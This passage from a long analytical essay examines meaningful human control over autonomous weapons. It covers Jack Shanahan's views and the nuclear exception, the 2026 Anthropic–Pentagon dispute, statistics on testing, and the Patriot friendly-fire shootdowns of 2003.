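Test results also go out of date. Shanahan spent over a year with a group of engineers studying a scenario about an autonomous underwater vehicle, which cannot communicate with its operators in anything like real time. He told the panel that any AI model drifts in new conditions, so the navy will need to send updates to vehicles while they are under water. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has a project to work out how. A vehicle that isn't updated may run software that no longer suits the sea around it, but an updated one may run software that differs from what the testers approved.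 If every new version counts as a new system, the rule against first use in combat would require new trials each time, which would be very slow for an army that is changing its software to keep up with the enemy. If an update does not count, the rule protects much less than it seems to. The life-cycle paper also tells the Pentagon to "embrace field to learn principles", but doesn't say how much its forces may learn from fighting.

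A strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war. Shanahan told the panel that he had few facts about it, but his instinct after a career in targeting was that people, not AI, had made the mistake. He thought that the target was already in a database as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, that a school had since moved in, and that nobody had noticed. He said AI might prevent such an error in future by flagging that a commercial map shows a school there.

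If he is right, Minab supports his point that humans are a poor benchmark, but it also counts against relying on control before release. The mistake he describes was in the target list, which people drew up and approved before the launch. An unsupervised autonomous weapon depends on that kind of preparation even more than a piloted aircraft does, because no one is there to notice a playground at the target.

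### Norms instead of arms control

Shanahan has long been uneasy about treaties on military AI. Breaking Defense (2019) reported that Shanahan, then head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said he did not use the term "arms control" for AI, which he regarded as largely a commercial technology. He was more interested, "at least as a starting point", in international rules, norms and behaviour.

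This preference fits the life-cycle argument. If the right amount of human control depends on the weapon, the mission and the latest evidence, a treaty that sets one amount for every case will soon look wrong. Governments can revise a norm more easily than a treaty, and they can follow it without agreeing on what an autonomous weapon is.

However, under a norm, each government would judge for itself whether its testing was good enough. Shanahan would allow humans to be removed only if the weapon had been tested to a high standard, and much of the evidence for that would be secret. If China announced that it had thoroughly tested an unrecallable munition and no longer needed anyone to supervise it, American officials would have no way to check the claim and would probably assume the worst. A treaty would not automatically solve this problem, since inspectors cannot easily see what software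 a drone is running, but it could at least require governments to show some evidence.

By 2026 he seemed more open to formal measures. He told the Council on Foreign Relations panel that Chinese participants in the unofficial talks had heard so much about American AI in the Iran war that they assumed the United States would use it everywhere, even in nuclear forces. He listed nonproliferation, guardrails and international agreements as possible responses, and said, "They're going to be hard to get, but you need something."

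### The nuclear exception

Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, argues that launching nuclear weapons "must remain a distinctly human responsibility". This is one decision he would leave to humans regardless of the evidence.

Shanahan builds on a statement from November 2024, when US President Joe Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is short and non-binding. France and Britain have issued similar ones, and an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) proposed that Xi and President Trump bring in the other nuclear powers and work out how to verify the promise. Even friendly governments have struggled to agree on wording. Shanahan notes that an early draft of an American-led declaration on military AI called for human control over nuclear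 decisions, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, is the usual example of why a person should decide. In 1983, a computerised warning system reported an American missile launch, but Petrov correctly judged the alarm false and did not alert his superiors (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*).

Shanahan thinks that keeping a person in the final decision to launch nuclear weapons is the easy part. He worries more about AI that shapes what that person believes. On this view, a leader could make the launch decision herself and still have little control over it. An error in one model could pass through connected systems and reach a president as high-confidence intelligence, perhaps with only minutes left to decide. A language model that an analyst used for an unrelated task could also influence an intelligence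 assessment without anyone recording it. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options.

Some of Shanahan's reasons for making nuclear weapons an exception apply more widely than others, and some are hard to reconcile with his willingness to remove humans elsewhere. Death, for example, is just as irreversible for someone killed by a loitering munition as for someone killed by a nuclear weapon.

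Shanahan says machines cannot replicate moral judgment, common sense or an understanding of context. If this rules out letting a machine decide to launch a nuclear missile, it also seems to count against letting one decide to kill a truck driver. The life-cycle paper describes making machines ethical as "impossible". Shanahan could reply that with an ordinary autonomous weapon, a human has already made the moral decision by choosing the area and the type of target. But a president could also decide in advance that a machine should launch if it detects a certain kind of attack, and Shanahan clearly would not accept that.

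A better reason to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons is the scale of the harm. Armies accept that some shells will land in the wrong place, but Shanahan writes that the standard of accuracy and reliability in nuclear operations is "absolute". Human control is also easier to keep over nuclear weapons, because a launch is a single decision that a state hopes never to make. A commander with forty munitions might face hundreds of decisions in an afternoon.

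The rest of Shanahan's argument suggests that a human must stay in control because nobody can ever produce the proof required to remove one. Testers can send a munition against decoys many times, but they cannot rehearse a real nuclear crisis, and Shanahan says that no current model or simulation captures the complexity of the whole nuclear system during one.

This reason does not apply only to nuclear weapons, though. A first battle between two large swarms would also be very hard to rehearse. Some conventional attacks could also lead to the nuclear decision that the exception is supposed to protect. Shanahan warns that AI able to find missile submarines could make a state doubt its ability to retaliate and tempt it to strike first. An unrecallable underwater weapon that sank such a submarine by mistake would be far worse. If the exception exists to prevent accidental nuclear war, it should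 probably cover all autonomous attacks on nuclear forces and their warning systems, including those made with conventional weapons.

AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that two experts from a long-running US-China dialogue have suggested something similar for cyberattacks. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to decide whether to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare, and a hotline for AI incidents. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the term for different amounts of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. The hotline would help only if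 officials answered it, and Chinese officials refused American calls during the 2023 "spy balloon" incident.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the question of when a machine is ready became a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, would not lift its restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which it said were the only two restrictions it wanted.

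Pirate Wires also reports Anthropic's claim that its technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. This resembles Shanahan's view, because better evidence could in principle remove the objection. But Briefly's *Anthropic's autonomous weapons stance could prove out of step with modern war* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argued that the military depends on human judgment to avoid violating people's constitutional rights. A soldier can refuse an unlawful order. If the worry is losing that check, a more accurate model does not remove it, and a perfectly obedient one might make it worse.

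The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, insisted that the military should be able to use the models for "all lawful purposes". CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) summarises the department's case as needing the most capable AI, without guardrails, to stay ahead of competitors. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, accused Amodei of wanting to control the military personally. He also believed the company had leaked the talks to the press and singled out the two most frightening issues they had discussed.

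Part of the Pentagon's position is reasonable, because voters can remove a government but not a supplier, and a commander does not want to learn during a battle that a company has forbidden what the law allows. But Hegseth's formula, "all lawful purposes," would make the Pentagon the only judge of whether Claude was ready for use in a weapon, even though the Pentagon is in a hurry to use it. Shanahan told the Council on Foreign Relations panel that nothing in Directive 3000.09 prohibits lethal autonomous weapons that use AI, so under that formula the Pentagon could put Claude in one, subject to its own reviews.

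Hegseth summoned Amodei on Tuesday 24 February and gave him until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to comply. Up to $200 million in contracts was at stake, according to Small Wars Journal's *What's behind the Anthropic-Pentagon dispute?* (2026). Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply its models without guardrails, and to declare it a "supply chain risk", which would push military contractors to stop using the models. The two threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that Claude is both indispensable and dangerous.

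Anthropic refused, and on 27 February the Pentagon rejected its red lines. Human Rights Watch took this as a sign that the department was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards, in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). The same day, Trump directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, as CNAS's *The Pentagon and Anthropic* (2026) records. By 5 March the Pentagon had made the supply-chain designation, according to a Reuters report that Fudan University cites.

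Anthropic went to court, and in late March a federal judge temporarily blocked both the designation and the ban, without deciding whether a language model is fit to control a weapon. In April the government said it intended to appeal, Defense One (2026) reported, while Trump told an interviewer that the company was "shaping up" and could be of great use.

Shanahan, whose Maven project technology workers had once protested, sided with the company on both restrictions. He wrote that "no LLM, anywhere, in its current form" should be considered for a fully lethal autonomous weapon, and that it was "ludicrous even to suggest it". LLMs are large language models, such as Claude. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, republished the post in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*. Shanahan also called over-reliance on such models at this stage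 "a recipe for catastrophe", according to Briefly's *Here's what smart people are saying about Anthropic's public spat*.

But he called for government, industry and academia to work out together how to govern frontier models from every company, rather than leaving Anthropic to settle the matter alone. This would deal with a weakness in Anthropic's approach, since a restriction in one contract binds only one supplier. OpenAI, Google and xAI also had contracts with the military, and an open letter quoted by Fortune accused the Pentagon of trying to get Google and OpenAI to accept what Anthropic had refused.

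Shanahan's verdict is firm, but it applies only to language models, and the words "in its current form" limit it to those of February 2026. Each later model would need a fresh judgment based on the kind of evidence he asks for. The classifier in Horowitz's tank-hunting munition, by contrast, would have learned from one narrow set of pictures and would be deterministic, so the same image would always produce the same answer. Testers can examine such a system far more thoroughly than a model that can respond to almost anything. Someone could therefore agree with Shanahan's whole post and still launch that munition with no means of recalling it.

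## Is control before release enough?

A commander who launches a munition that nobody can recall must make all her choices about it beforehand. Several officers and scholars think those choices can amount to human control. Critics reply that she cannot control an attack if she does not yet know its time, place or target.

### The case for control before release

Brennan Deveraux, a US Army major and strategist, argues in *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026) that humans always control autonomous weapons because people design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. He thinks that talk of a human in, on or out of the loop focuses too narrowly on the last moments of a strike. He would widen the loop to include everything people decide about a weapon's design and use, so that no weapon could fall outside human control.

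This definition makes his claim true but nearly useless. An officer who released a hundred munitions over a city without checking who lived there would also count as being in control, because other people designed the munitions and she chose the city.

Deveraux's proposals are much stricter than his definition of control. He wants the Pentagon to train and certify the people who plan and launch these weapons, partly through simulated missions. Standing orders would specify who may release which weapons. A division or joint task force might have to approve a weapon that flies deep into enemy territory, while a battalion could launch a less controversial one. Staff would complete a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas, permitted targets and the longest time the weapon may operate without human contact. He accepts that autonomous weapons will sometimes attack the wrong target, so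 he also wants investigations and perhaps a database of mishaps like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation. The officer who attacked the city would have broken several of these rules, however "control" is defined.

The Dutch government has taken a similar position, known as the "wider loop". Amoroso and Tamburrini, two Italian academics who reject this position, describe it in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* as the view that commanders exercise meaningful human control when they plan an attack. The view has some basis in how armies work. For a strike on a bridge, a team of analysts and lawyers may spend days or weeks choosing the target and the weapon, while the pilot who drops the bomb may have only seconds to notice a problem.

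In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre (2015) found three elements of control in how soldiers use weapons they already accept. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to be sure that the attack is lawful. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its operators, so that people can use it as they intend. A "fire and forget" missile can have all three elements even though nobody can recall it.

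In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, said that commanders must have full awareness of the target area and a means of rapidly aborting an attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that some weapons, such as a thrown rock, have never been possible to stop once released.

The objection works against a rule for every weapon, but it barely applies to weapons that search for hours. Horowitz and Scharre themselves worry that a faulty autonomous weapon could attack many wrong targets. They don't require recall, but they do require sufficient information, which could rule out some weapons that can't be recalled. An officer who launches a six-hour search may know enough about the area for the first ten minutes, but she can only guess who will be there in the fifth hour.

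Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, doubts that last-minute human control is worth much. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she proposes that states demand "meaningful human certification" instead. A senior person would certify that a target is legitimate, and under what conditions. The manufacturer and the armed forces would also have to prove that the weapon identifies targets and responds to events better than humans do in similar circumstances. She would end American manufacturers' legal protection against claims over battlefield accidents.

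Cummings supports this with two disasters. In 1994 American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two American helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. An investigation found that 130 human errors had led to the shootdown. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but planners had the wrong coordinates for it.

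These cases, like the Minab strike as Shanahan explains it, show that humans are unreliable, but they are weak evidence for certification because people made the mistakes before release. A well-tested weapon given the same wrong coordinates would also have struck the embassy.

### Design alone and the decision to launch

Deveraux, the Dutch government, Horowitz and Scharre, Cummings, and Jack Shanahan would all have a person decide on the particular attack rather than leave everything to the designers. But Deveraux's wide definition of the loop would also cover a weapon with no such person, such as a border launcher that fires whenever its sensors detect armoured vehicles. Its designers might have chosen the target profile ten years earlier, without knowing which road it would guard or who would be using that road.

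A simple calculation shows how much the decision to launch can add. Suppose that a munition flies at 100 kilometres an hour and scans a strip one kilometre wide, always over fresh ground. It covers 100 square kilometres an hour. Suppose also that each square kilometre contains two protected objects, such as buses or houses, and that the software mistakes one protected object in 1,000 for a target. Then:

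Expected errors = area scanned × protected objects per km² × error rate

In six minutes the weapon scans 10 square kilometres and 20 protected objects. At one error per 1,000 protected objects, the expected number of errors is 0.02. In six hours it scans 1,200 protected objects, and the expected number rises to 1.2. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−expected errors).

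| Mission | Protected objects scanned | Expected errors | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six minutes | 20 | 0.02 | 2% |
| One hour | 200 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Six hours | 1,200 | 1.2 | 70% |
| Six hours over desert (one object per 50 km²) | 12 | 0.012 | 1% |

The true risk would be somewhat lower, because a munition that blows itself up can make only one of these mistakes and might find a real tank first, but the comparison still holds. The software is the same in every row, but the risk ranges from 1 to 70 per cent depending on where the commander sends the munition and for how long. To make the six-hour mission as safe as the six-minute one by design alone, engineers would have to reduce the error rate to one in 60,000.

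Control that includes the decision to launch is therefore much stronger than control by design alone. But the commander can use this table only if she knows roughly how many protected objects are in the area and that number stays about the same while the munition flies.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven identify two incompatible proposals in the debate. One is that following NATO's existing targeting procedures gives humans enough control. The other is that a human must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. The philosophers argue that it is hard to judge between such proposals without a theory of what control is.

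Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. For example, someone with severe agoraphobia may agree that he ought to help a stranger in the street, yet be unable to go outside. His decision does not respond to a reason he accepts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the process by which humans act, and derive two conditions it must meet.

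The *tracking* condition requires the weapon to respond to the relevant moral reasons of humans and to the relevant facts around it. Checking this means asking how the weapon would behave in other circumstances. For example, would it detect children at the target and act differently, and would it avoid reporting children when there were none? A munition that destroys an empty barracks fails the condition if it would have destroyed a full school in the same way.

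Good test scores don't establish tracking. The philosophers describe an image classifier that seemed excellent at telling wolves from huskies but relied on snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

The reasons a weapon responds to can be those of designers, lawmakers or others rather than those of the person who launches it, so a weapon beyond recall could in principle be under meaningful human control. A munition that attacks only warships in an empty stretch of ocean may have few reasons to respond to. Over a town, it would have to respond to reasons such as a passing school bus or a wounded crew climbing out of their tank. The radar-hunting Harpy would fail to do so, because it would attack a radar even if a family had arrived beside it.

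There are also reasons to call off an attack that no sensor can detect. If two governments sign a ceasefire an hour after launch, the tanks below look the same as before. A munition can respond to the ceasefire only if someone can send it a signal. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require recall, but their tracking condition seems to need something close to it on a long mission.

The *tracing* condition requires that people can always trace what the system does back to at least one human involved in its design or operation. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, explains that this person must be able to understand what the system can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for it. The person needs suitable training and a practical way to act on that responsibility, so an army cannot satisfy the condition just by choosing a lieutenant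 to blame.

A well-trained commander could meet this condition at the moment of launch. The usual example of tracing is a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive safely when he crashes but is responsible because he gave up control earlier, by choosing to drink when he knew he would drive. Unlike drunk driving, launching a munition need not be reckless, but the example shows the limits of tracing, which identifies someone who must answer for the crash but doesn't prevent it. Blaming a careful commander may also be unfair, which is the problem of responsibility gaps.

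The philosophers' example of an airline pilot is more useful. Modern airliners have automatic systems that steer them away from a collision. Before he flies, a pilot should check, or have others check, that the system will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he neglects this and the system then prevents him from acting as he should, he is responsible because he neglected the check. A commander who makes the same check on an unrecallable munition will find that she cannot stop it after launch. She should therefore launch it only if she has good grounds to believe that she will not need to stop it.

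Kozlovski adds that reasons do not always favour a single action, and that the framework's account of tracking does not cover what a system should do when they don't. Kozlovski's main example is hiring, but the problem is worse in war. Two conscientious commanders might disagree about whether destroying a radar is worth the probable deaths of two civilians. If the weapon is to act alone, someone has to settle that question in advance, and a software threshold would settle it the same way for every radar.

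### What changes after launch

The main objection to relying only on control before release is that the facts can change afterwards. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by experts from a Swedish peace institute and the Red Cross, starts from the point that an autonomous weapon is triggered by its surroundings, so the user does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. An attack is lawful only if the assumptions behind it continue to hold. For example, a house may be a military objective while enemy soldiers are using it and stop being one when they leave.

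Lawyers disagree about when such an attack begins. Boulanin and colleagues say it begins when someone activates the weapon, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target profile is in direct danger. This view partly supports the case for control before release, since a human clearly decides to attack. But it also means the attack lasts for the whole flight, and the commander's judgment at launch has to remain sound throughout. On a rival view, the attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target, so no human decides when it begins.

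The law also requires attackers to do everything feasible to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. A commander with no link to the weapon cannot cancel its attack, and she may never learn that she should have. Even if she argues that cancelling was not feasible, the law also covers her choice of a weapon she could not recall.

Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that planning-stage control may be enough for some attacks on targets that planners already know about and can map with reasonable certainty. They find it "largely unhelpful" for targets that turn up during the mission, because the planners never saw them. They consider it most troubling where civilians live, because the state still owes those people a duty of care after launch but gives up its ability to influence what happens to them. They add that the Red Cross has rejected the wider loop as an account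 of what the law requires.

Amoroso and Tamburrini want human control to catch a weapon's mistakes before they harm civilians, keep someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes life-and-death decisions. They use five levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, instead of requiring the same control over every weapon.

| Level | What the human and the program do | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept it |
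|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Program suggests targets; human chooses | By default |
| 3 | Program selects; human must approve | Targets planned in advance, or places such as deserts and the high seas if a human confirms that no civilians are there |
| 4 | Program selects and attacks; human can veto | Defence of occupied sites and vehicles, as with the Phalanx |
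| 5 | Program selects and attacks within limits that humans set at launch | Never |

States would have to agree on any exception to the two highest levels of control. The exception would depend on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making would be reasons for more human control, because they make a weapon harder to predict.

This scheme allows some weapons that nobody can recall. A missile that a pilot fires at a chosen tank is at level 1, even if nobody can stop it after launch. But a tank-hunting munition with no link to an operator is at level 5, so Amoroso and Tamburrini would reject it wherever it is used.

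That rule is probably too strict. The submarine-hunting CAPTOR mine would be at level 5, but there are no civilian objects at that depth, so it's hard to see whom a human veto would have protected. The proposed rules do take surroundings into account and are looser for deserts and the high seas, but even there a human must approve each attack. They could allow level 5 where the area is so small and the time so short that the commander has in effect chosen the target herself. It would be difficult, though, to stop armies from gradually stretching the meaning of "small" and "short".

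### How much can testing prove?

Control before release also depends on knowing how the weapon will behave, and people rely on tests to find that out. Cummings thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets her standard against fixed, well-mapped targets, because it navigates by comparing the ground with stored images and is far more accurate than a pilot. Only a small share of targets are fixed and well mapped. She wrote in 2019 that engineers did not know how to test the software for possible errors when targets were moving or unexpected.

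Even a perfectly honest test programme would need to be very large. Suppose that a weapon has the same probability *p* of failing in every test, and that the tests are independent. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it passes them all, testers can be 95 per cent confident that *p* is below the value at which this chance would be only 5 per cent. That value is approximately:

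*p* = 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 tests with no failures. At twenty flights a day, this would take more than four years. If one test fails, they need about 47,000 tests in all. For the six-hour mission to be as safe as the short one, the error rate would have to be one in 60,000, and showing that would take 180,000 tests with no failures.

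Showing the software 180,000 pictures costs much less than flying 180,000 missions, but it tests only the classifier, not what happens when ice covers the camera or the munition drifts out of its area. Simulated flights include only the problems that someone thought to simulate. Cummings, in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, warns that relying on simulation alone could lead to "catastrophic oversights". She wants governments to invest in physical test ranges and agree on standard ways to evaluate these systems.

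The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and are a fair sample of the conditions in which soldiers will use the weapon. Thirty thousand tests without a failure in a dry summer are weak evidence of how the weapon will perform in fog or snow. Tests that use the same ten trucks on the same range are not independent. Cummings gives the example of a vision system that could identify a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine in normal positions but not when they were tipped over or at odd angles. Vehicles often end up in such positions on a battlefield, though rarely in traffic. Vision software has improved since 2019, but a long record of success in one setting still does not give a failure rate for another.

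Test results are an even less reliable guide when an enemy is trying to deceive the weapon, because an enemy, unlike the weather, looks for weaknesses. Suppose that a certain paint pattern makes the software mistake a tank for a bus, and that one vehicle in a million happens to have it. Then 30,000 random tests have a 97 per cent chance of missing the problem. Once the enemy discovers the pattern and paints it on every tank, the weapon will fail almost every time. The enemy could also put a convincing decoy beside a clinic to draw a strike onto the clinic. The original test result may have been correct, but only as a measure of how often the weapon fails by chance.

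Testers can hire people to play the enemy and try to fool the weapon. This is worth doing, and Directive 3000.09 calls for tests against opponents who adapt. Such tests find particular weaknesses, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how many the mock enemy missed.

These limits are worse for systems that can respond in more ways. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings (2025) calls for a halt to using generative AI to guide or direct any weapon until researchers can model and predict its hallucinations (false outputs). Her earlier proposal would have allowed any weapon that passed a strict enough test.

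### Narrow missions, time limits and retesting

Defenders of control before release can reply that a weapon only needs to be shown safe for a particular mission. A munition that attacks warships in one stretch of sea during one season will meet far fewer kinds of object than one that hunts vehicles across a whole country, so testers can cover a larger share of them. The commander can also change the area to suit the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues suggest keeping civilians out during the operation, which makes the commander's assumptions about the area more likely to stay true.

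The reply works for some missions. A navy may be able to close a small area of sea for an hour, and its testers may know nearly everything that could enter it, but hardly anyone can close a city for a day.

A short time limit keeps the commander's information current and, as the calculation above shows, greatly reduces the risk of error. But it also rules out long searches, which are often the reason for buying an autonomous weapon.

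Deveraux's own examples show how strong the temptation is to allow a wider range of targets. He says that armies could limit these weapons to easily recognised targets, such as air defences and tracked vehicles, but objects that this would make them less useful. In one of his imagined missions, munitions watch an enemy supply route and may attack any group of three or more vehicles, a description that would also fit a column of refugees or an aid convoy. In another, they look for command posts deep behind enemy lines by searching for tents that give off strong radio signals, but field hospitals also have tents and radios. He does propose limits on time and area, and planners could add further checks to the target profile. But on these missions the weapon may be far from anyone who could notice a mistake.

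Retesting is the best answer to changing conditions. Engineers can add each new decoy or paint pattern to the tests, correct the software and check that the old cases still work. A fresh statistical guarantee would need another 30,000 tests without a failure each time, so in a war they would probably run fewer. They would also need to learn about failures in the field. Deveraux's proposed database depends on units reporting them, but he acknowledges that some strikes could happen without any human being aware of them. He suggests using surveillance afterwards to check what the munitions hit. If none is available, the record would show only that a munition did not return, whether it destroyed a tank or a bus.

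## Does a human who can still intervene really control the weapon?

Control before release leaves gaps, so many people want a human to stay in or on the loop until the weapon strikes. Supervisors protect people only if they notice that something is wrong, have better information than the machine and act in time. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from air-defence crews and from software that proposes targets, because weapons that can't be recalled have no supervisor to study.

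### Schwarz's three obstacles

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that people can be morally in control of AI-enabled weapons, even when they have the authority to stop them. She starts from the same theory of responsibility as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, and describes three obstacles to meeting its conditions.

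A human who can intervene may not really control the weapon, partly because of how people think when they work with computers. People make most everyday decisions quickly and automatically. Careful reasoning is slower, and stress or a deadline easily disrupts it. When a computer offers an answer, people tend to accept it without looking for evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias. They also tend to assume that an opaque machine has good reasons for its output, as they might with an expert colleague.

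Another obstacle is that much of what the operator knows about a target comes from the machine she is meant to check. The system can use only what someone has turned into data, which is easier to do for chairs and cats than for friendship or enmity. An officer who receives a dubious order from a human commander may know his training and prejudices and can challenge him on that basis, but she rarely knows as much about a classifier. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) gives the example of the Pentagon's Maven software. Its developers had trained its image recognition on pictures from the Middle East, and it was of little use for following refugees in Ukraine until the developers added pictures from Ukraine.

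The last obstacle is lack of time. Weapons like the Phalanx act very fast, and Schwarz points out that software that predicts what is about to happen also creates a sense of urgency, which pushes people to act rather than deliberate.

These obstacles vary greatly between weapons. The operator of a Phalanx has very little time to intervene, but the operator of a munition that circles for an hour and needs approval before it dives has much more. Schwarz concedes that training and long experience might overcome the first obstacle, though she notes that frequent software updates keep changing the system an operator has learned. Her argument is a good reason not to assume that a human with a veto is in control, but it does not establish that no human could be.

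### Approving a target and choosing one

Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, is stricter than Amoroso and Tamburrini, who adapted his five levels of control. Ideally, he argues, a human would deliberate about a target before starting any attack. He would also accept a program that lists targets for a human to choose from, if she has time to think about each one. But he rejects a program that picks a target and asks her to approve it, or one that attacks unless she vetoes it. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow both in some settings.

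Sharkey separates choosing from a list of targets and approving a single suggestion, even though a human says yes in both cases, because quick, automatic thinking turns fragments into a convincing story. People loading muckrakes onto a truck can look like people loading rifles. A man firing a rifle looks hostile to someone who hasn't seen the wolf that is after his goats. With a list, the operator at least has to compare options instead of just confirming one story. Sharkey warns that ranking the list removes much of this benefit, because operators will tend to take whatever is at the top.

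He cites an experiment by Mary Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it were significantly less accurate.

Another problem with a veto is that the attack goes ahead if the operator is unsure and does nothing. Sharkey argues that this undermines the law's presumptions in favour of civilians. He makes no exception for defensive guns, which seems too strict when a missile is flying at a warship over open sea and there is little to deliberate about.

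### How Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who had worked with the system for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* that it has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if the crew authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless the crew stops it. Operators can also abort an interceptor in flight, so humans can still recall the weapon after launch.

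Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that as the aircraft began to descend, a Patriot crew's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The Patriot's computer identified such missiles partly by their flight path, and the Tornado's descent matched its criteria.

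The crew could check by sending an electronic query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which friendly aircraft answer automatically. They got no answer. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler code, but this battery had not loaded it. The crew also couldn't see the wider airspace, because their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States and they could reach headquarters only through another battery. They had about one minute to decide. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

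Commanders then had units put their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until a person acted. According to Hawley, this extra step helped to cause the next shootdown. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. A tactical director at battalion headquarters wanted to prepare and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the interceptor shot it down, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

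The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different account, based on a summary from US Central Command. People at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile. Each report made the others "increasingly confident", and the command centre then ordered two missiles launched. It is therefore unclear whether anyone meant to fire, because in Hawley's account the human safeguard itself triggered the launch.

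The Army's board of inquiry thought that the tactical director had enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch but did not, and it recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls the board's judgment hindsight bias. Central Command announced that it would not discipline anyone.

### What the inquiries blamed

None of the inquiries blamed the shootdowns on automation bias alone. The British board blamed the Tornado shootdown on the computer's overly broad description of a missile, the rules of engagement, the missing codes and communications, the faulty IFF and the planning of air routes. It also cited the crew's training, which had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. Central Command stressed the IFF failure and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

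The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot system was designed for a different kind of war. Its designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, so they made it largely automatic. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the 30 days of the campaign, and the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles.

Those numbers make even very good software untrustworthy. If the system mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be false. In fact, two of the 11 American engagements hit friendly aircraft. The automation also protected people, since none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

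Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory found automation bias. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley traces it mostly to earlier decisions by designers, trainers and commanders, who had left the crews to monitor a machine and taught them to trust it. The general in charge of air defence described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley had warned about these problems in 1992, but the Army later cut its crews' training and experience level.

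It is hard to say how much difference a more sceptical crew would have made. The crew in the Tornado case did check, but got a misleading result. A crew less inclined to trust the symbol might still have waited a little longer, which would probably have been enough to avoid the mistake.

### Experiments on automation bias

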